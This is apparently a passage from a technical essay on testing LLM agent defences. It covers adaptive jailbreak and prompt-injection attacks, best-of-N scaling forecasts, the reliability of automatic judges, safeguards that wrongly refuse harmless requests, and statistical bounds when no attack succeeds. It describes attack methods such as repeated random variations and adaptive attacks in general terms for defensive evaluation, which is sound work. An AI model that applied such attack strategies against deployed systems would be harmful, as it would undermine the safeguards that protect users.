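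For the refund agent, both answers are useful. A filter that a determined expert can get past may still stop most people who paste in a trick from a forum, which is why Nasr and colleagues also think filters are worth having. That may be enough protection for refunds, but not for customers' addresses.

### Controls

Even a test with a strong, adaptive attacker can produce a misleading result. A sound experiment also needs an undefended baseline, a fixed version of the system, attack goals that the developers haven't seen, human checks of the judge, and a measure of how often the system refuses harmless requests.

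Without an undefended baseline, a developer can credit the defence with protection that the model already had. AgentDojo's static attacks never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, so a new defence tested only on that model could have received a perfect result without doing anything. Bayoumi and colleagues likewise excluded two well-known sets of harmful requests because their undefended models complied with only 0.7% and 2.2% of them. Developers also need to run the adaptive attack on the undefended system. Zhang and colleagues report no adaptive rate for an undefended agent, so their results can't establish how much SnapGuard still helps at 80.6%. At the shop, some testers should attack a copy of the agent with its safeguards switched off.

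The version has to stay fixed during the test because otherwise the final rate doesn't describe any single system. Suppose the company patches the filter each evening after seeing that day's successful attacks. By Friday the testers may have stopped succeeding, but the week's average mixes results from five different filters, and nobody has tested the last one with fresh attacks. The company should let the test finish, make its repairs and then start a new test. It also can't apply an old result to a new model. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that robustness rose between models for some kinds of attack and harm and fell for others.

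Evaluators should also be cautious about small changes between versions. When Bayoumi and colleagues repeated their attack on an unchanged system, the totals were identical, but the outcome changed for about a quarter of the individual goals. When a company points to one attack that no longer works, it may only be seeing this variation.

Developers can also fit a defence to the test, often without meaning to. If the company spends months blocking refunds for "missing" parcels, a test of that goal will give a better result than the shop can expect for other goals. The shop could write 50 attack goals, give the company 30 to work with and keep 20 secret until the test. If attacks succeed much more often on the secret 20, the company has fixed only particular cases. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) argues that testers need both unseen attacks, to test whether a defence generalises, and a new round of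 adaptive attacks, to test whether it has merely moved the weak point.

### Checking the judge

Most experiments produce too many responses for people to read, so researchers use a program, called a judge, to determine which attacks succeeded. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested four judges on 596 responses that people had already labelled. One, a classifier trained for the job, caught 97.4% of the harmful responses, but 16.5% of the responses it flagged were harmless. The other three, small general-purpose language models given short instructions, raised few false alarms but caught only 65%, 17% and 6% of the harmful responses.

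Gao's figures imply that people judged about 45% of these responses harmful. For the same responses, the classifier would have given an attack success rate of 53%, and the three language models 36%, 8% and 3%. Gao didn't tune the instructions or test the largest models, so a careful team could probably get closer to the human figure than 3%. But a reader who sees only an attack success rate of 8% can't tell whether the system resisted the attacks or the judge missed harmful responses.

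Errors in the other direction matter more as systems improve. The classifier wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless responses. If it made mistakes at that rate on a system that attackers really breached on 1% of goals, it would report

0.01 × 0.974 + 0.99 × 0.16 ≈ 0.17,

or 17%. The true error rate would probably be lower, because a strong system mostly gives plain refusals, which are easy to classify. Still, most of the reported successes could be mistakes.

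An adaptive test gives the judge more chances to be wrong, because the attacker stops at the first apparent success. If a judge mistakes 2% of failed attempts for successes, and its errors are independent, ten attempts will produce a false success on about 18% of goals. Bayoumi and colleagues used one classifier throughout and argue that its errors therefore don't affect comparisons between conditions. This is reasonable for comparing two defences, but less so for comparing one attempt with ten. Some of the increase they found might come from the judge's errors, although it is unlikely that all of it does.

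The attacker may also find the judge's weaknesses by accident. In one experiment by Nasr and colleagues, an attacking model raised its score through repetition alone, without achieving anything that mattered. The researchers checked all their successful attacks by hand, and in their contest human judges heard appeals against the automatic scoring. A team with less time can have people label a random sample of both successes and failures, then use the labels to correct the reported rate. The sample should come from the new test. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) discusses how automatic judges that agree with people on familiar material can fail when the attack, the model or the data changes.

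It is better to avoid using a model as the judge where possible. Zhang and colleagues worked out every result from page addresses, the agent's actions and server logs. The shop can do the same for refunds by comparing payments with order records. Somebody still has to check that the rule for counting an attack as successful matches the harm. For example, AdaptiveVPI counts an agent as compromised if it types anything into the attacker's sign-in form, even if it doesn't give away a real password.

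### Counting refusals of harmless requests

A safeguard can lower the attack success rate by refusing more requests, including harmless ones, so a tester who measures only attacks will tend to prefer the safeguards that wrongly refuse the most customers.

Bayoumi and colleagues tested a layered defence on 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. It raised the share that the model refused from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama. It barely changed how often the models refused 200 truly harmful requests. In the AgentDojo tests, the Protect AI filter cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%, and the adaptive search still succeeded 90% of the time. DeAction, one of the few defences that reduced compromise in AdaptiveVPI, raised alarms in 43 of 60 harmless runs with the browser-use agent.

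Zhang and colleagues also tried to repair WARD-2B by training it on their attack pages. The compromise rate on those pages fell from about 90% to zero. But the retrained detector flagged 39% of harmless pop-ups with the computer-use agent and 77% with the browser-use agent, compared with 1% before retraining. It had apparently learned to treat pop-ups in general as attacks. If the detector had been tested only on attack pages, it would have looked like the best defence in the benchmark.

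Refusals can also distort comparisons between models. According to the red-team study of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, much of Fable 5's apparent advantage against one kind of adaptive attack came from refusing to engage at all. Refusing may be right when a request is dangerous, but the shop would want to know whether the model also refuses ordinary requests, such as a customer's question about a broken vase.

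Models will refuse requests chosen to look harmful more often than ordinary ones, so Bayoumi and colleagues' percentages overstate how often most customers would be refused. The shop should instead use its own tickets in their usual proportions, and send them to the same version of the agent that the testers are attacking.

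## Predicting success over many attempts

Suppose the company selling the refund agent tries one attack on each of several hundred goals, and 9% of the attacks succeed. The shop's claim covers an attacker who can send 200 tickets, so the shop needs to know how much the success rate rises with repeated attempts. Testers could attack every goal 200 times, but an attacker with a script may make thousands of attempts, more than most testers can afford to run. Testers therefore need a way to predict the chance of success within many attempts from a much shorter test.

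### Why a single-attempt rate says so little

If each of N independent attacks succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N, the same formula used for repeated runs of one ticket. For p = 9%, that chance is 61% within 10 attempts and 99.99% within 100.

However, 9% is an average over goals, and some goals are much harder than others. In the most extreme case, attacks always succeed on 9% of the goals and never on the rest, so the attack success rate is 9% whether the attacker gets one attempt or a million. A single-attempt rate of 9% is therefore compatible with anything from 9% to 99.99% within 100 attempts. Any variation in difficulty makes the true rate lower than the formula predicts, because attackers tend to achieve the easy goals early, leaving only the hard ones for later attempts.

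Results for recent models are just as ambiguous. The Decoder reported an attack success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts for Opus 5. That rate could stay at 2% no matter how many more attempts are made, if a few goals are easy and the rest are impossible. If all the goals are equally hard, it would reach 74% within 1,000 attempts.

*Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of two defences on Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, with 100 attempts at each of 100 goals. Self-assessment, in which the model checks each request before answering it, stopped 99.8% of individual attempts. A separate classifier stopped 95.6%. If all goals were equally hard, the attacker should have achieved about 18 goals against the self-assessment and 99 against the classifier, but actually achieved 12 and 10. A buyer comparing only the per-attempt figures would have expected the self-assessment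 to be about twenty times better.

### A power law and its explanation

In best-of-N sampling, an attacker tries up to N random variations of one request and stops when one succeeds. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) tested this with 159 harmful requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, complied with 0.6% of them when asked once without variations. The success rate rose to 41% within 100 variations and 78% within 10,000.

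For many models, the results fell close to a simple curve. If A(N) is the attack success rate within N attempts, then

−log A(N) ≈ aN^(−b),

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. This is a power law, which appears as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Hughes and colleagues fitted the line to the first 1,000 attempts and extended it to 10,000 for text, or 7,200 for images and audio. The predictions were off by 4.6 percentage points on average. They were consistently too low for the models that turned out to be easiest to break.

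The power law is puzzling because the chance that N attempts at a single goal all fail is (1 − p)^N, where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and this falls exponentially. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain how averaging over goals with different values of p can produce a slower decline. After 1,000 attempts, a goal with p = 10% has almost certainly been achieved, but one with p = 0.01% still has a 90% chance of not having been achieved. As N grows, the remaining goals are increasingly the very hard ones, so the average chance of failure falls slowly. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that this average follows a power law with exponent b if the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1). Under mild conditions, the converse also holds.

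This also explains why attacks on Llama 3 8B, an exception in the original data, succeeded faster than any power law would predict. Every request succeeded within the budget, so no group of extremely hard requests slowed the average down.

### The beta-binomial method

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turn this explanation into a forecasting method. Testers make n attempts at each of K goals. Goal i has an unknown probability θᵢ of success on each attempt. The method assumes that these probabilities follow a Beta distribution across goals, with density

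f(θ) = θ^(α−1) (1 − θ)^(β−1) / B(α, β).

Here α and β are positive numbers that set the shape of the distribution. The constant B(α, β) = Γ(α)Γ(β)/Γ(α + β) makes the total probability 1. The gamma function Γ extends factorials to fractions, with Γ(m) = (m − 1)! for positive whole numbers m. The average success probability is α/(α + β). A smaller α means that more goals have a success probability near zero.

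Testers can't observe θᵢ. They observe kᵢ, the number of successes in n attempts at goal i. Averaging the usual binomial formula over the Beta distribution gives the beta-binomial distribution:

P(kᵢ) = C(n, kᵢ) × B(kᵢ + α, n − kᵢ + β) / B(α, β),

where C(n, kᵢ) is the number of ways to choose which kᵢ attempts succeed. Feng and colleagues multiply these probabilities over all K goals and find the α and β that make the product as large as possible.

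Fitting the counts directly is better than treating kᵢ/n as the true probability because it treats zero successes in 100 attempts at a goal as evidence that θᵢ is small, not as proof that it is zero.

The forecast follows from the fitted distribution. All N attempts at a goal fail with probability (1 − θ)^N. Averaging this over the Beta distribution gives the share of goals that survive:

1 − A(N) = B(α, β + N) / B(α, β) = [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + N) / Γ(α + β + N)].

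As N grows, the last ratio approaches N^(−α), so for large N

A(N) ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α).

For α = 0.4 and β = 4, the average success probability is 0.4/4.4, or about 9%, and Γ(4.4)/Γ(4) is about 1.69. The table compares this distribution with a set of goals that all have a 9% success probability.

| Attempts | Same 9% for every goal | Beta distribution with α = 0.4, β = 4 |
|---|---|---|
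| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 61% | 41% |
| 100 | 99.99% | 74% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 89% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 96% |

In this distribution, about 30% of the goals have a success probability below 1%, and 12% have one below 0.1%. For large N, each tenfold increase in attempts reduces the share of goals with no successful attempt to about 40% of its previous value, since 10^(−0.4) is about 0.4. The empirical power law is nearly the same formula when A(N) is close to 1, because −log A(N) is then close to 1 − A(N). In that case, b corresponds to α and a corresponds to the ratio of gamma functions.

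Feng and colleagues mostly use an "anchored" version, which starts from the success rate that testers measured within n attempts:

A(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − A(n)) × (n/N)^α̂,

where α̂ is the fitted value of α. Suppose that testers make 100 attempts per goal and 26.4% of the goals survive. With α̂ = 0.4, the share that survives 1,000 attempts should be 26.4% × 0.1^0.4, or 10.5%. The forecast is therefore 89.5%, very close to the exact 89.4%. Because it starts from a measured rate, this version can partly correct for a Beta distribution that doesn't quite fit.

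The 74% in the table is the chance of achieving one randomly chosen goal within 100 attempts at that goal. Feng and colleagues also consider an attacker who picks a new goal at random for every attempt. Each attempt then has the average 9% chance of success, so the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 99.99%. An attacker who wants a particular customer's address has to keep trying the same goal, but one who will accept any undeserved refund can switch goals, so the shop should plan for the higher figure.

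### How accurate the forecasts are

Feng and colleagues tested the method on the same 159 requests that Hughes and colleagues used. They covered all 12 combinations of three attacks, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B) and two automatic judges. For each request, they collected 10,000 attempts to establish the true rates. They then used the method to predict success within 1,000 attempts from only 100 attempts per request.

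The method's mean absolute error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the baseline, which treats each observed rate kᵢ/n as exact. The paper's introduction gives 1.25 for the method, but the errors in its results table average 1.66.

The baseline does badly because it assumes that any goal with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed. A goal with a 0.5% success probability per attempt has a 61% chance of no successes in 100 attempts, but less than a 1% chance of none in 1,000. In its worst case, the anchored method predicted a rate of 82.5% when the true rate was 88.6%, which was still much closer than the baseline's prediction of 67.0%.

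When attacks succeed on nearly every goal, an error of 1.66 points is large relative to the few goals that remain. In one case the predicted success rate was 96.4% and the true rate was 98.7%, so the method overestimated the number of goals on which attacks failed by a factor of 2.7. The forecast was too low in nine cases and too high in two, so it usually understated the risk.

A developer who ranks attacks by their success on a single attempt can misjudge which is the greater threat over many attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack written by a trained model had a fitted single-attempt success rate of about 27%, compared with 15% for random variations in the text. Within 15 attempts, the random variations had overtaken it, and within 1,000 they had achieved 93% of the goals, compared with 75% for the trained model's attack. The fitted α was 0.16 for the trained model and 0.37 for random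 variations, so the trained model had many more goals on which it almost never succeeded. One passage in the paper associates a small α with fast growth, but the paper's formula implies the opposite.

The beta-binomial approach is slightly older than this paper. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues used it in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) for mathematics and programming problems as well as jailbreaks, and found it more accurate than fitting a straight line to the logarithms. In their tests, the straight line sometimes predicted success rates above 100%. The points used to fit the line all come from the same attempts, so their errors aren't independent. The early part of the curve may also reflect goals that no longer matter when N is large.

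Biroli (2026) raises a more serious challenge in *Escaping Alignment*, arguing that no fixed exponent is right. In attacks on two small Qwen models, the measured exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at several hundred or a thousand. Biroli instead models success probabilities with a roughly log-normal distribution, which contains fewer extremely hard goals than a Beta distribution. When Biroli fitted both models to 100 attempts and extrapolated to 10,000, estimates of the surviving share were typically off by a factor of 1.7 to 2 with the Beta distribution and about 1.2 with the alternative. If Biroli is right, forecasts with a fixed exponent will tend to understate an attacker's success, which matches the errors that Feng and colleagues found.

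Biroli mostly tested random noise added inside models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, so it isn't clear that the same distribution would fit written attacks on a leading model. The Beta distribution also passed a statistical test of fit in 9 of Feng and colleagues' 12 cases. Either distribution is probably good enough for a tenfold extrapolation, but the choice matters for a hundredfold one, and a short test provides little information about the very hard goals that would show which distribution fits better.

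Some goals may also be impossible. If the payment tool cannot pay more than $200, an attacker can't get $300 in one payment, however many tickets they submit. The Beta distribution implies that attackers eventually achieve every goal, so Feng and colleagues suggest an extension in which a fraction π of goals is impossible and A(N) levels off at 1 − π. But testers who see zero successes in 100 attempts can't tell whether a goal is impossible or succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, so they would have to justify π by examining how the system works.

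### Rare behaviour among many queries

So far the attacker has repeated attempts at a fixed set of goals. A deployed system also faces many different queries. The refund agent handles 2,000 tickets a day, or 730,000 a year, and the company might have tested it on 1,000. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict how bad the worst of these queries will be, even if none of the tested ones caused a failure.

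Testers measure each query's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that produced a safe answer might still have p = 0.0001. The value of p therefore shows how close each query came to causing a failure.

The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Jones and colleagues convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which is higher for riskier queries. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. For many distributions, the upper tail is approximately a straight line:

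log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b,

where a is negative. (These constants are unrelated to the a and b of the power law.) Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. One query in n should then score above

Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a,

and converting this score back gives the elicitation probability, exp(−exp(−Q(n))).

For example, suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10^(−6), and one in 1,000 has one above 10^(−4). The straight line implies that each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here two-thirds. One query in 100,000 should therefore have a probability above about 10^(−1.8), or 1.7%. The highest probability found in a test of 1,000 queries would be about 0.01%.

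In the main experiment, Jones and colleagues generated up to 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and tested Claude models from 2024. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to make forecasts for sets of 10,000 to 500,000. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten. The comparison method fits a normal distribution to all the scores, not just the highest.

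| Quantity forecast | Error of tail fit | Error of normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among n queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries with a probability above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one bad answer, with one answer per query | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 means a forecast is off by a factor of about 50. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the forecasts for the highest probability were within a factor of ten, which implies that many of the others were off by a factor of a thousand or more. These figures are for the probability that a model produces one specified sentence. That probability is quick to calculate but often tiny. In a smaller test, they sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key word. The average error fell to 0.17.

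The tail fit was too low in only 34% of the forecasts for the highest probability, which is reassuring for safety. But in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found the reverse on real user prompts marked as toxic. Their forecasts of the highest probability that an answer would begin with an offensive word were too low for all eleven models they tested. They point out that the method needs a straight tail and a test set that includes the kinds of query that turn out to be worst. Suppose one in 20,000 of the shop's tickets contains a whole legal contract pasted in by the customer, and the agent handles these tickets very badly. A test of 1,000 tickets will probably include none of them, and the line fitted to ordinary tickets gives no information about them.

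Very small elicitation probabilities also take many samples to measure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling to reduce the number needed. The method alters the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, samples from this unsafe version, and weights each answer by how much more or less likely the original model was to produce it. With 500 samples, it could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. It requires access to the model's internals, so the shop would have to rely on the developer to use it.

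They also asked five models the same 313 harmful questions 10,000 times each, without trying to jailbreak them. When asked once in its most predictable setting, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions. Across 10,000 samples per question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

With this many samples, even a judge that wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless answers would report a false success on about 63% of questions, if its errors are independent. Hughes and colleagues read every flagged answer themselves to catch these errors. Biroli had people check a sample of 500 answers, and they agreed with only 14% of one judge's flags and 79% of another's. Biroli's forecasts were accurate with either judge, so accurately forecasting a judge's verdicts doesn't necessarily mean forecasting actual harm.

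### When the assumptions fail

These methods assume that each attempt is an independent sample. Zhang, Liu and colleagues found that one of their own attacks broke this assumption. It used the same text every time, and they had turned off the model's deliberate randomness, so their hundred attempts were one attempt repeated. They recommend counting the distinct responses to each goal and dividing by the number of attempts. After they fixed the problem, this ratio was between 0.97 and 1 in their main tests. A low ratio isn't always a problem, since a filter may return the same refusal every time, but testers should find out why it is low.

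The goals must also resemble those that attackers will pursue. The fitted α and β describe one combination of goals, attack, model and judge, and may change if any of these changes. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a question could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

The accuracy of the forecasts also depends on the number of goals. When Feng and colleagues reduced the number of goals from 159 to 40, with 100 attempts at each, the average error rose from 1.7 to 2.9 points. For the same total of 800 attempts, 80 goals with 10 attempts each gave better forecasts than 40 goals with 20 each. The shop's 20 secret goals would therefore be too few for a reliable estimate of α, however many times testers attacked each one.

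A forecast also stops applying if the company changes the filter or the shop blocks an account after ten suspicious tickets. A blocked attacker cannot make the other 990 attempts without opening more accounts.

These forecasts assume that attackers don't learn, and real attackers are more likely to violate this assumption than any other. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that use the results of earlier attempts, and Jones and colleagues leave out adversaries who adapt their queries to the model. Forecasts like theirs may therefore be much too low for an adaptive attacker.

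The shop can partly avoid this problem by treating a whole attack as one attempt. In its planned trial, each tester has eight hours and 200 tickets and can learn throughout. If the shop assigned several testers to each of many goals, θᵢ would be the chance that one tester achieves goal i, and N would be the number of attackers who pursue that goal. This would still assume that the attackers work independently, which would no longer be true if one of them published a method.

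## What can be concluded when no attack succeeds

Forecasts of an attacker's success over many attempts start from attacks that worked. Suppose testers attack the refund agent 300 times and never get any money. They have no successes to extrapolate from, and the observed rate of 0% is a poor estimate of the true rate, because an attack that works one time in 1,000 would fail 300 times in a row about 74% of the time. But 300 failures make a high success rate implausible, and testers can calculate how high a rate they have ruled out.

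### The bound from zero failures

Let p be the chance that one attack succeeds. If the trials are independent, the chance that all n of them are clean is (1 − p)^n, which falls as p rises. The usual convention is to reject any p that would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest value that remains satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3/n approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 trials with no successful attack, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is about 1%. If the true rate were 1%, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once.

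| Clean trials | 95% bound on the success rate | Chance of a breach within 1,000 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | over 99.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 9.5% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1% |

The last column assumes the highest breach rate that the test doesn't rule out. The true rate may be far lower, or zero. But to be 95% confident that the chance of a breach within N attempts is below 5%, a shop still needs about 58N trials without a breach, because ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58. For 1,000 attempts, that is about 58,000 trials.

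Public test sets are much smaller than this. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) reviewed eight of them, and the largest had 2,100 items. A perfect score on that set would give a bound of 0.14%.

Readers should check which version of the bound a developer has used. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-sided interval, which replaces 0.05 with 0.025 and raises the bound for 300 clean trials from 1.0% to 1.2%. The paper applies this interval to repeated answers to one fixed prompt. In its example, the model gave no harmful answers at a low randomness setting and four at a higher one, so a clean result at one setting may not hold at another.

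A clean sample also leaves open the possibility that harm never occurs. Nazeri and colleagues can sometimes rule this out by steering a search towards harmful answers and adding up the probabilities that the original model assigns to the ones they find. The total can't exceed the true probability of harm if the judge has labelled the answers correctly. A developer with access to the model's internals could therefore prove that harm is possible even if ordinary sampling produced none.

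### What counts as a trial

The shop planned to hire 60 testers and give each of them up to 200 tickets. Testers learn from one ticket to the next, so a whole campaign is again only one trial, as Kaur also argues. If no tester obtains money, the shop has 60 clean trials and a bound of 4.9% per attacker, which is below the 10% in its claim. Counting 12,000 tickets as separate trials would wrongly give a bound of 0.025%, about 200 times lower.

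By the same reasoning, hours of effort don't count as trials. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes a test in which 183 people spent over 3,000 hours without finding a jailbreak that worked on all ten forbidden questions. If the participants worked independently, the bound is 1.6% per participant.

Fixed attacks can also be less independent than they look. Suppose the 300 attacks consist of 30 templates with ten variations each. A standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variations per template and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With ρ = 0.1, the 300 attacks count as about 158 independent trials, and the bound rises from 1% to 1.9%. If the variations of a template always succeed or fail together, the attacks count as only 30 trials, and the bound is 9.5%. Kaur warns that this correction is only a rough guide, but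 positive correlation clearly raises the bound.

The calculation also assumes that testers notice every successful attack. If a judge catches only 65% of breaches, the 1% bound becomes 1.5%. If it catches only 6%, like the worst judge Gao tested, the bound becomes 17%.

### The limits of testing alone

Engineers faced the same arithmetic much earlier with safety-critical software. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) considers the aviation requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. They point out that even this rate allows about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

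They asked what an observer with no prior opinion should conclude from a clean test. If the observer treats all failure rates as equally plausible at the start, the chance that a system which has run for t₀ hours without failure will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

The chance of lasting another t₀ hours is therefore one half. To have even odds of a billion more hours without failure, the observer must first see a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years.

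The corresponding formula for separate trials is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), where m is the number of future attempts. Even after 300 clean trials, the refund agent would have only a 23% chance of surviving 1,000 more, so it would probably fail at least once. This is still much better than the worst case in the table because the formula averages over all possible rates, including very low ones.

In the same year, Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* by calculating how long testers would have to wait for a failure. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait 114 years on average to see one failure, which is too few for a good estimate.

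Repairing faults during testing doesn't solve the problem. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the improvement in six programs as testers removed bugs. Even if the trend continued perfectly, finding the last bug necessary to reach the target would take 45,000 to 680,000 years, depending on the program. Littlewood and Strigini add that a repair can introduce a new fault, so confidence in the repaired version must come partly from new testing. If the refund agent fails on trial 150 and the shop patches it, 150 clean trials after the patch give an upper bound of about 2% on the failure rate. The shop can't add the 149 clean trials from before the patch.

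Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, their target needs only about 1.3 years of testing. Testers can similarly save time with language model agents by running many copies at once. If 100 copies of the refund agent each handle one ticket a minute, they get through 30,000 tickets in five hours. Establishing a bound of one in a billion would still take 57 years, and testers can't copy a skilled human attacker.

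### What prior evidence can add

Evidence other than test results can also justify trust in a system. Before testing, a Bayesian assessor expresses beliefs about the failure rate as a probability distribution, called the prior, and then updates it with the test results. The prior might be based on the system's record elsewhere, the methods its developers used or an inspection of its code.

Strong priors can justify strong conclusions, but then the test contributes little. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an assessor who has seen a system run for 1,000 hours without failure can conclude that it has a 50% chance of running for a million more only if they put that chance at 46% before the test. A developer's good record also helps less than one might hope. If an observer starts with no opinion of a development method, and it has produced a sufficiently reliable system five times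 out of five, the chance that it will do so again is 6/7, or about 86%.

An assessor may also find it hard to justify a complete prior. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) develops a more cautious approach. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, considers every prior consistent with them, and adopts the one that leads to the most pessimistic conclusion.

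Suppose an assessor has inspected the shop's permission check and is 80% sure that attacks succeed at most once in 10,000 attempts. The assessor has no idea what the rate is otherwise. Salako and Muhammad's formula then gives these minimum chances that the agent survives its next 1,000 attempts:

| Clean trials so far | Minimum chance of surviving 1,000 more attempts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 72% |
| 300 | 81% |
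| 3,000 | 88% |

In the worst case after 300 clean trials, the remaining 20% of belief is on an attack success rate of about 0.17%. An agent with that rate would pass the test 60% of the time but survive the next 1,000 attempts only 19% of the time. More testing makes this case less plausible, but the minimum probability of surviving those 1,000 attempts can never exceed about 90%, because the assessor never claimed that the rate was below one in 10,000. The result depends mostly on the inspection, so a mistake there would undermine it.

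The formula assumes independent trials. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) found that, when prior evidence is weak and tests may be correlated, a longer run without failures can lower a conservative assessor's confidence, because strongly correlated tests would also produce a very long run of identical results. If the shop's filter silently blocks the testers' account on the third ticket, the other 297 refusals provide no new information about the agent.

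In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back on their earlier work and thought that its basic message still held. Faster computers had made much longer tests feasible, but this made other doubts more important, such as whether the test software and the program that judges the results are themselves correct. They also clarified that they had set no fixed limit on how low a failure probability anyone can demonstrate, although many people had cited them as setting one at one in 10,000 or 100,000. What testers can show depends on the system, the evidence and the confidence they want.

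They would now put more emphasis on that confidence and on the probability that a program has no faults. This makes sense for the permission check. If a few dozen lines of code refuse every payment above $200, an inspector may reasonably be 99% sure that they always work. We have no comparable basis for believing that a language model is perfect.

### Estimating what testers haven't seen

Even a long test will probably miss some kinds of failure altogether. The Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking German codes in the Second World War, gives the chance that the next test will reveal something new:

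chance of a new type ≈ f₁ / n,

where f₁ is the number of types seen exactly once and n is the number of tests.

Suppose the shop tests 2,000 ordinary tickets. The agent refunds nine late returns and sends three double payments, and four other types of failure occur once each. The chance that the next ticket reveals a new type of failure is about 4/2,000, or 0.2%, so the shop should expect one about every 500 tickets. This works because if one of the 2,000 tickets is removed at random, the chance that it showed a type of failure found on no other ticket is exactly 4/2,000. That failure would be new to anyone who had seen only the other 1,999 tickets.

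If no attack succeeds, however, there are no failure types to count, and the estimate is zero. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) avoids this problem by counting types of behaviour instead. It studies fuzzing, in which one program generates huge numbers of inputs for another and checks for crashes. Each path that an input takes through the code counts as a type. If no crash has been seen yet, a crash would be a new type, so the chance of a new type should be at least as high as the chance of a crash.

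Böhme ran a fuzzer on a widely used image library. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, it had found no crashes, but it had taken 447 paths exactly once. The estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore 447/63.6 million, or about 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had been taken exactly once, and the estimate had fallen to 8 in 10 million. The expected wait for a new path had grown from about a minute and a half to 15 minutes, which gave the tester a reason to stop.

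If the inputs were independent, the rule of three would give a much lower upper bound on the chance that the next input causes a crash, about 5 in 100 million after 12 hours. The Good–Turing estimate is more useful for judging how much behaviour remains unexplored, but it isn't a guaranteed upper limit either. If ten tickets all take the same path through the refund agent, the estimate is zero, even though ten clean trials are very weak evidence.

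The choice of types also matters. *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) addresses the overestimates that result from counting individual pieces of code as separate types. If one unusual input runs 20 connected pieces for the first time, it adds 20 to the count, although testers have made only one discovery.

### Gaps in deployment data

In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) propose using the same idea to measure how well a machine learning system's data cover the situations the system will meet. They divide those situations into states and add up the probabilities of all states that occur in the data fewer than a chosen number of times. If that number is one, the total is the probability of the unseen states, which is what Good–Turing estimates.

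They report that about 95% of the probability lies in states with fewer than five examples, both in data from wearable motion sensors and in 275 hospital admissions sorted by the first four characters of the main diagnosis code. They take this agreement as evidence of a general problem in machine learning.

The evidence for that is weak. With only 275 admissions spread over so many diagnoses, most diagnoses were bound to have few examples. The figure also rises as the states become more specific. In another set of sensor data, the researchers increased the number of states from 14 to 78 by adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement. They also calculated their published results from observed frequencies, which give unseen states a probability of zero, so the results leave out the probability that Good–Turing is meant to estimate.

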